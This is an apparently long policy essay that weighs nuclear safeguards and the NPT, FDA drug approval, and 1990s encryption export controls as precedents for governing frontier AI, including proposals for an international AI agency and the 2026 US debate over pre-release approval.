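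The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its members accepted a bargain:

- The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could join without giving up their weapons, but could not help others to get them.
- Every other member gave up the right to nuclear weapons and agreed to IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material.
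- Members could export nuclear material and specialised equipment to those countries only under IAEA inspection.
- All members kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.
- All members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty were slow to keep their promise to work toward disarmament. The combined number of American and Soviet warheads grew until the mid-1980s because the Soviet Union kept building more. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built weapons outside it. Even so, many countries with the necessary industry, such as Japan and West Germany, never built a bomb. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because both also had American military protection.

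In a 2025 RAND study summarised by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty succeeded after the Baruch Plan had failed because, by the late 1960s, each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both gained from keeping the bomb away from other countries. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

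The NPT also required little of the superpowers, since neither had to open its weapons plants to the other. When they limited their long-range missiles in 1972, they checked on each other with satellites and other intelligence. Neither let the other's inspectors into its missile sites until a 1987 treaty, thirty years after the IAEA opened. An agreement that let American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI companies would resemble the 1987 treaty more than the NPT.

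### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each NPT member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and plant designs to the IAEA. The agency then tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" soon enough for other governments to react. A significant quantity is roughly what a country would need for one bomb, allowing for waste in manufacturing.

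| Material | Significant quantity | Standard goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if unused |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Low-enriched uranium has a higher threshold and a longer deadline because a country would have to enrich it further before using it in a bomb.

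The accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking. At regular intervals the plant's operator measures everything on site, and inspectors check a sample of the measurements. They then calculate:

*material unaccounted for = starting stock + arrivals − departures − final stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator finds 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for, which could be theft, material stuck in the pipes or measurement error.

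Measurement error matters most at large plants that handle material as liquid or powder. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not detect the theft of enough plutonium for one bomb from the annual accounts alone, so they also put seals on containers, install cameras and take stock more often. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few microscopic particles can show how highly a plant has enriched uranium.

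### What inspectors have missed and caught

The worst failure was in Iraq. During the 1980s inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong, while the government ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they inspected. Inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but signing it is voluntary.

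Inspectors can detect and report a violation, but other governments have to act on it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused further inspections, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

In 2002 an exile group revealed a hidden enrichment plant in Iran, and inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium. In June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten significant quantities. Inspectors had measured the stock closely, but neither their reports nor years of diplomacy had removed it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and afterwards the agency could no longer verify where the material was.

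Inspection works best when the government being inspected wants others to believe it. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors compared its uranium production records with the uranium it still had and found no sign that it had kept any back.

### Proposals for an AI counterpart

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Their agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute, test whether it met safety standards and restrict how its developer could release the results. The IAEA has no equivalent to that last power. The following month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but said that only member states could create one.

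According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution, with the IAEA as a guide. In July 2026 he proposed a more modest, American idea, a brokerage-style standards body.

These were brief suggestions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, works out a fuller system of four institutions, most of which borrow a specific nuclear function:

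| Institution | What it would do | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Make companies show that a large training run is acceptably safe before they start it | Safety cases for nuclear power plants |
| International AI Agency | Set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and spread the benefits of AI | The IAEA |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny large numbers of advanced chips to countries that fail the agency's checks | The NPT's export rule |
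| Allied public-private project | Train frontier models jointly at secure sites | None named; the Manhattan Project, which Britain joined as a junior partner, is the closest |

Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly, as the IAEA did. National institutes would first test models and agree on methods. Monitors could later send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The monitor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, although Belfield says the method still needs research and trials.

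AI has no good equivalent of the significant quantity. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA has used the figure of 8 kg for decades. The usual substitute is the number of calculations used to train a model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so a fixed limit would gradually let dangerous models through. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts regularly lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. Governments would then have to keep agreeing on new figures, each of which would restrict some companies more than others.

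Belfield also thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of distrust, espionage fears and Chinese anger at American chip controls. The NPT also started without China, which joined only in 1992, but the United States and the Soviet Union, the main rivals of the time, both signed it in 1968. An AI agency made up of American allies could make their companies safer, but it would not show that rivals can inspect each other.

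### Objections to an AI agency

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that governments built the nuclear system out of a well-founded fear of nuclear war, whereas there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that major governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will show how serious particular dangers are. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. This gives Belfield some support, since it is evidence of a danger to computer security, though not of a threat to human survival.

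Countries may not need to agree fully about the risks of AI to cooperate on controlling it. Talks on international control of the atomic bomb failed in 1946 even though everyone knew what the bomb could do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because the superpowers had a common interest in keeping the bomb from others. The United States and China might likewise cooperate to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, even if they disagree about superintelligence.

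Another objection is that inspectors can find uranium but not software. Afina and Lewis note that building a bomb requires nuclear materials, which leave measurable traces. In their AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear system "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They think AI has nothing of that kind, since even advanced chips have been smuggled and China may learn to make its own.

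Belfield agrees that a finished model is easy to copy, but says that training one takes huge data centres full of expensive chips, which inspectors could monitor much as they monitor uranium enrichment. This is a good answer before a model exists, but it doesn't help once someone has published or stolen the weights. An AI agency could monitor who trains the most capable models, but it could not track every copy as the IAEA tries to track plutonium.

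Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra bombs bring little benefit once a country can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious equivalent point. A government that agreed to stop improving its AI might therefore give up more than the superpowers did when they limited their missiles. It would give up less in an agreement on safety tests or security.

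Some critics reject the IAEA as a model for AI because they think the agency has failed. Afina and Lewis also oppose copying it, but they call its safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq and say it has helped to reverse most of the violations it found. Their judgement was fair in 2023, but events in Iran have since weakened it. The agency's record suggests that an AI inspectorate could detect many violations at declared sites, but it gives less reason to expect that anyone would stop a determined government.

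Private companies lead in AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing it whatever governments do. Belfield answers that an agency would need to watch only the five to ten largest companies. International inspectors already visit commercial chemical plants under the treaty banning chemical weapons, so private ownership does not rule out inspection. But companies can resist, as American drug companies did in the 1990s when they lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have an even stronger reason to object, because a leak of their model weights could give away the whole product.

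### Narcotics, bombs and the case for détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) uses the nuclear precedent to argue for a quick deal between the superpowers. He describes two AI races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. He compares them to the power struggle among American mafia families in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the narcotics trade was growing, and to the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union in the same period, when the two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

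Ferguson's narcotics analogy likens about five AI companies to the five mafia families, with both groups competing for a huge new market that the government can't control. He wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The analogy fits the rivalry but is little help in working out how to end it. By his account, criminal trials in the 1980s broke up the mafia's ruling commission, but AI companies are legal businesses, so a government could regulate them without having to defeat them.

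Ferguson's nuclear comparison leads him to propose détente, a deliberate easing of tension backed by arms control. He fears that China, seeing itself fall behind in AI, might try to take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance of AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading.

The difficulty is timing. Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviet Union did not feel ready to limit its weapons until it had caught up, but he argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. Stalin was in that position in 1946 and chose to build a bomb. China's leaders could make the same choice, particularly if an agreement would preserve the American lead. The opportunity may also be short. Ferguson cites Anthropic's own estimate that others, including developers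 of freely available models, would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement. In September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

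The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still referred to AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

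On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel gives either country a right to inspect anything. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It let the two governments reach each other quickly in an emergency but put no limits on their weapons. The NPT opened for signature in 1968.

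## Medicines: proof of safety before sale

A government can control what companies sell at home without a treaty. In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug until its maker has convinced the FDA that it is safe and effective. Supporters of pre-market approval for AI want developers of frontier models to carry the same burden of proof.

### The case for approval

Companies can sell most products first, and a regulator or an injured customer has to prove harm afterwards. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that this works badly with the biggest technology companies, which can treat a fine as a routine expense. A drug company that fails to win approval loses all the revenue it hoped to earn from the drug. A regulator therefore has the most power over a company just before a product goes on sale.

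*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as the power to make a company test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the company may proceed. The regulator needs both, because a company could ignore bad results if there were no veto, and the regulator would have no basis for a decision without the tests. The combination also gives drug companies a good and lasting reason not to mislead the regulator, since they earn more from their newest drugs than from old ones and will soon need its approval again.

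Requiring approval can also produce knowledge. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom AI Now cites, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do. A company in a hurry has little commercial reason to investigate, but an approval rule would give it one.

### Two disasters and two laws

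In 1937 American law let a company sell a drug without checking whether it was poisonous. That year the chief chemist of the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents* (1995), and many of them were children with sore throats.

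The FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search for Elixir Sulfanilamide. They went through sales slips one by one and recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons made. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. If its maker, Massengill, had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to act.

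A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, an official history. It passed after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

In 1960 another company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, as Clarke notes in *50 Years Ago*. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because she thought the safety evidence was too weak. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

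Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but many American patients still received it. While the application was pending, the company supplied tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 people in what it called clinical trials, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of those people were pregnant, and 17 of them later reported having babies with deformities.

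Congress closed that gap in October 1962. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* summarises the new law, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled studies of people who had consented. Companies also needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug and could no longer go ahead just because the agency had not objected.

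Reformers had a bill in Congress before each disaster, and the deaths and injuries persuaded enough members to pass it. Advocates of requiring approval for AI would prefer not to wait for a similar disaster. Carpenter and Ezell point out that learning from accidents worked reasonably well for drug regulators but could fail with AI if the worst accident left conditions that were hard to escape.

### How a drug gets approved

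The process has grown since 1962. A company now goes through these steps:

1. **Laboratory work.** It tests the drug on cells and animals to look for poisonous effects.
2. **Permission to test on people.** It sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans. The FDA has 30 days to review them and can stop the trial from starting.
3. **Trials.** It tests the drug on people in three phases.
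4. **Review.** It applies for approval, normally with data from two large controlled trials. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists examine the evidence and may inspect the company's records.
5. **Labelling.** The FDA reviews the label, which tells doctors what the drug is for, how much to give and what can go wrong.
6. **Monitoring.** After sales begin, the company reports serious side effects and may have to run more studies.
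7. **Withdrawal.** If the drug proves too dangerous, the FDA can take it off the market.

The FDA's *Step 3* gives typical figures for the trials:

| Phase | Main purpose | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a tolerable dose and immediate side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Look for early signs of benefit and more side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
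| 3 | Show whether patients benefit, and find rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the last column gives a success rate of only 6 or 7%. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed studies covering six decades and found somewhat better odds, with about 80% to 91% of drugs failing after they entered trials. (Several of the authors belong to groups that oppose animal testing, which matters more for their explanation of the failures than for the count.)

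Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, the chance that it appears among 3,000 people taking the drug is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) reports that 166 drugs left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them, and the makers discontinued the other 88, often for commercial reasons. Withdrawal is still uncommon. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites a withdrawal rate of less than 2% for new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011.

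The whole process is slow. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2022. The median time from applying to test a drug on people to approval was 8.3 years, or 7.0 years for drugs in one of the FDA's faster programmes.

Hinton's figure of about a billion dollars per drug is roughly right, but most of that money does not go on proving that the successful drug is safe. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average direct cost of a new drug at $172.7 million, or $879.3 million including failed drugs and the cost of tying up capital for years. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, a study of 38 drugs approved in 2019, estimates a median of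 $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion on the same basis. An AI approval system would cost that much only if most models failed after years of expensive testing.

### A frontier model in place of a drug

Each step of drug approval has a possible counterpart for AI, but the two differ at every step:

| Drug | Frontier model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | Tests during training | Someone could steal or misuse a half-finished model |
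| Permission to test on people | Permission to train the model, or to let staff use it | AI companies use new models internally without asking anyone |
| Three trial phases | Tests by the company and outsiders, then release to growing groups of users | Experts have no agreed list of harms or pass marks |
| Review for a named disease | Review for release | A general model has no named use |
| Label | Published conditions of use | No doctor or pharmacist stands between the model and most users |
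| Monitoring | Incident reports and usage records | A developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies |
| Withdrawal | Ending access | Nobody can recall downloaded weights |

The lack of a named use, which doctors call an indication, makes it hard to apply the FDA's test to general-purpose AI models. The FDA weighs a drug's benefit to patients with a particular disease against its harm, so it can accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. The maker of a general-purpose model seldom claims that it does any one thing, so a regulator has no benefit to weigh against the harm. Drugs also find new uses, but only for other illnesses, a far narrower range than the uses of a general AI model. Thalidomide's makers, for example, sold it as a sleeping pill before doctors began to recommend it for morning sickness.

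A drug's molecule also stays the same after approval, while an AI model keeps changing. Developers update it, and customers can retrain it on their own data or connect it to tools that let it do new things. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a changed model is a new product, or to apply what regulators learn about one version to the next. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical software by letting a maker submit its planned changes in advance. If the FDA accepts the plan, those changes need no new approval. A similar rule would cover routine updates to a frontier model, but not an ability that its developer did not expect.

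Unlike an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf, an AI model can cause harm before it is approved. Its developer may already be using it internally to write code, and a thief could copy its weights. An approval rule that applied only to sales would miss both dangers. The FDA's rules once had a similar gap, which let 20,000 Americans take an unapproved sedative in trials. Congress responded by regulating the trials themselves.

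*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes to do much the same for AI. It borrows mainly from the way American regulators certify new types of aircraft, and would work as follows:

- A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of compute first applies for permission. It describes the model, predicts how its abilities will grow and shows that its security is adequate.
- During training, the regulator monitors progress and writes a list of conditions for release. The developer plans an experiment to test each one.
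- After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
- If the model passes, the regulator states how the developer may release it and what precautions must continue afterwards.

The proposal lists five main difficulties, and the first is unsanctioned use of a model inside the company. A regulator can see that a model is on sale, but may not notice that a few hundred employees are using it. The other four are writing a complete list of conditions, designing reliable experiments, finding a better threshold than compute, and keeping the burden on companies low.

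The last difference is how completely a product can be recalled. In 1937 the FDA recovered more than 97% of a poisonous medicine that shops and doctors had distributed across 15 states. An AI company that keeps its model on its own computers can do better, because it can cut off every customer at once. Published weights can't be recalled, so approval before release matters most for open-weight models.

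### Which product should need approval?

AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, both studied the FDA and disagreed about what an AI regulator should approve. AI Now thinks the FDA's method best fits applications, such as a program that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, because a regulator can check whether the program works for its purpose. It thinks the underlying model may pose an insoluble problem, because nobody can list all the harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for models.

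The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends one approval for the model and a second for risky applications. The report draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It finds the models at least as complex, more novel and possibly as dangerous. It would put the main check on the model because thousands of products may be built on it, and a fault would spread to them all.

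Whether a regulator should check the model or each use of it depends on the danger. Bias against some job applicants shows up in a particular use, so the regulator has to look there. The ability to break into computer networks is present wherever the model is, so checking each use would come too late. AI Now's objection still applies to this second kind of danger, because a regulator can test only for dangers it has thought of.

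AI Now also points out that patients in a drug trial consent to the risk, whereas employers and police forces often use AI on people who never agreed to it and may not know about it. It therefore wants evidence that such systems work. Most AI policy concentrates on harm, but a useless system that rejects job applicants does damage even if it is perfectly secure.

Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Ezell are more doubtful than either institute. They argue that drug approval depends on conditions that took most of a century to develop. Regulators know what a drug is, who makes it and what usually goes wrong, such as liver damage. They can also see that a trial is taking place. Doctors and insurers provide another check because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they distrust. AI has few of these supports. Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles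 are enforcing the rules and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk. A later section discusses whether tests can supply such signs.

They do not rule out approval. The 1906 drug law gave the government power only over drugs already on sale, and the power to block a drug before sale came decades later, after statistics and pharmacology had improved. Lighter AI rules, such as a duty to report test results, could prepare for approval in the same way. Starting with lighter rules is sensible only if the danger grows slowly enough for approval to be in place before a model with catastrophic abilities arrives.

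### Delay and the drug lag

Critics of the FDA say that its caution kills people. A patient harmed by a bad drug may appear in the newspapers, while a patient who died waiting for a good one usually goes unnoticed, so officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain with the United States and found that many new medicines had reached British patients first, a difference critics called the drug lag.

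The number of new drugs also fell after the 1962 law. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide* gives an average of 46.2 a year before the law and 15.7 in the decade after it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the drugs lost to the law would have been about as good as those that still reached the market, so patients had lost more than they gained.

The fall is real, but the law was meant to keep out drugs that did not work, so we cannot tell from the raw count how many of the missing drugs would have helped anyone. Other changes in the industry may also have contributed to the fall. Delay sometimes saves lives, too. American families were lucky that the United States was behind more than 20 countries on thalidomide.

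The FDA also reviews drugs much faster than it used to. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, its median review took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let it charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, and 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. Today most of the delay comes before the review. In Wong and colleagues' sample, drugs outside the faster programmes spent a median of 7.2 years in testing before their makers asked for approval. The faster programmes shorten testing by accepting earlier or less direct evidence, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival, on the understanding that companies will do more studies later, but companies often don't. Carpenter and Ezell cite a check on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

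Eight years of trials would be absurd for an AI model that its developer will replace within months. This is a strong objection to copying drug trials, but a much weaker one to a review lasting a few weeks. A short review would prove less about safety, however. Drug approval is informative largely because researchers spend years watching what happens to thousands of people, and no AI regulator could do that without holding back every model until it was obsolete.

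### Large companies and foreign rivals

Approval rules can protect the companies they are meant to restrain. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could leave only large developers in the market, and AI Now calls the FDA a clear example of regulation that hinders competition. Suspicion of this grew when large companies asked for such rules. In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain capability level, and Microsoft also lobbied for licensing.

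The usual reply is to exempt small developers by setting a threshold, as *Certified Safe* does with compute. A developer that can spend $100 million or more on training a model can afford to have it tested. The threshold works as long as only expensive models are dangerous, and it becomes less reliable every year as training gets cheaper. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may be easier to enforce in an industry with only a few large companies. A regulator could therefore come to depend on the same market concentration that its critics object to.

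Companies can also gain influence over the regulator through its budget. Because of the fees that made the FDA faster, it must regularly account for its spending to the companies it reviews, which AI Now thinks gives them leverage. The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless recommends compulsory industry fees, to give an AI regulator enough money to be independent. The two positions are compatible if legislators set the fee and the companies that pay it have no say in how the regulator spends it.

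A third objection is that an American approval requirement would not bind foreign developers, who could overtake companies waiting for permission. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States, but they moved towards the American ones, and many observers now consider Europe stricter. Foreign drug companies must also satisfy the FDA to sell to Americans, and border officials can stop shipments that break the rules.

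National approval protects a country less with AI than with medicines. Border officials cannot stop a download. A bad drug harms patients in the country that approves it, but a model that is good at breaking into computers could have victims anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines. National approval would still reduce the danger from the companies it covers, so US approval would help a good deal while American companies build many of the most capable models.

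### The American dispute of 2026

The question became practical in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed what its Mythos model could do to widely used software and gave access only to selected partners. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that officials were studying an executive order on models that might create similar vulnerabilities. He said companies would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported his remarks the same day.

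The government already had a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had completed 40 evaluations and had agreements with five leading companies to test models before release. The Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* relayed an estimate that the center had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024. The FDA had eight times as many field staff in 1937, before it had any power to approve drugs.

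Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, technology executives had objected, and the president and his advisers had their own concerns. The draft had asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days and kept participation voluntary.

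The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, had pushed for that language. The same day, Sacks responded to fears that the policy could become an "FDA for AI". He wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, in a post quoted by the conservative site NewsBusters in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

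That overstates the clause, which says that this part of the order does not create a power to license. It does not forbid one, and a president cannot stop Congress from passing a law. But Sacks was right about the practical effect. He welcomed the 30-day limit because companies could comply without delaying their releases, whereas Kelsey's review of thalidomide protected people because it delayed the drug's release until better evidence arrived.

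Hinton revived the idea on 6 October, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. His proposal goes further than Hassett's. It covers safety in general, while the June order concerns models with new abilities in cybersecurity. 凤凰网 reported that he sees the matter as urgent because people already use AI in many ways to improve AI. He guessed that the situation could be far worse within a year or two.

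Only Congress could give an American regulator the veto that Hinton has in mind. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework in 2023, and advocacy groups have since drafted model laws. By early December 2026, Congress had not required developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

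## Encryption: controls on software that did not hold

Even without an approval law, the US government took two AI models off the market in June 2026. It used an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It had used the same kind of control on encryption software in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000.

Critics of such controls argue that software is information, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. They say honest companies obey the rules and lose sales, while criminals and foreign governments get the software elsewhere or write their own. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post from the security company Corgea, applies this argument to AI. It says the encryption controls held back American companies and gave foreign competitors a head start.

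### Ciphers as munitions

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, dominated American work on encryption, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts. Academic researchers then began to publish strong methods, including one that British government scientists had already found in secret. By the early 1990s companies wanted encryption to protect online payments, and the NSA and the police feared losing their ability to listen in.

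The State Department classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. According to *Export controls*, an MIT CSAIL lecture slide from the time, people could break the law just by posting a program online where foreigners could download it.

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt messages too strongly for any known method to break. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

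The controls did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. Two years later supporters took a newer version out of the country as more than 6,000 printed pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned them to rebuild the program. In 1994 the State Department had already let an engineer named Philip Karn export a textbook on encryption, but ruled that a floppy disk containing the book's code was a munition.

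Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and asked officials whether he could publish it. They told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he challenged the rules in court. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. A three-judge appeals panel upheld her decision in 1999 by two votes to one.

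Bernstein v. United States did not end the controls, though it is often remembered as the case that did. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, which cancelled the 1999 ruling, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place.

The government retreated in two stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, but kept most of the restrictions. Companies could export somewhat stronger products if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. Few customers wanted such products, just as few had wanted the Clipper chip of 1993, a government design for encrypting telephone calls in which federal agencies would hold a copy of every key. In January 2000 the government let companies export ordinary retail products with keys of any length to most countries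 after a single review. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and American companies had been lobbying against the controls for years.

### What the controls achieved

The controls did weaken the encryption that most people used. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys (40 binary digits long). Netscape, an early browser company, therefore made a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. According to a book from Packt, Netscape could not really keep the 128-bit version within the United States, because people could download the browser freely. But many users abroad still used the 40-bit version.

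Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible values. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one encrypted Netscape session in eight days with about 120 computers. In January 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many possible values, so the same computers would need that many times as long.

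The NSA had far more computing power than a student, so it could presumably read much of what the export products were meant to protect. How much it learned is still secret, so outsiders cannot measure the benefit of the controls. Some of the harm came later. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

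Opponents of the controls sometimes exaggerate the harm too. Corgea credits strong encryption with making online banking and shopping possible. On his cr.yp.to blog (2024), Bernstein questions a similar claim about the relaxation of the rules. He asks why anyone should credit Amazon's growth to a change in encryption policy when customers may simply have liked a convenient shop with fast deliveries.

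The controls therefore had the most effect on people who used the encryption that came with their browser, and the least on anyone who sought out PGP. A similar rule for AI might reduce casual misuse, but it would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service.

### The spyware controls of 2013

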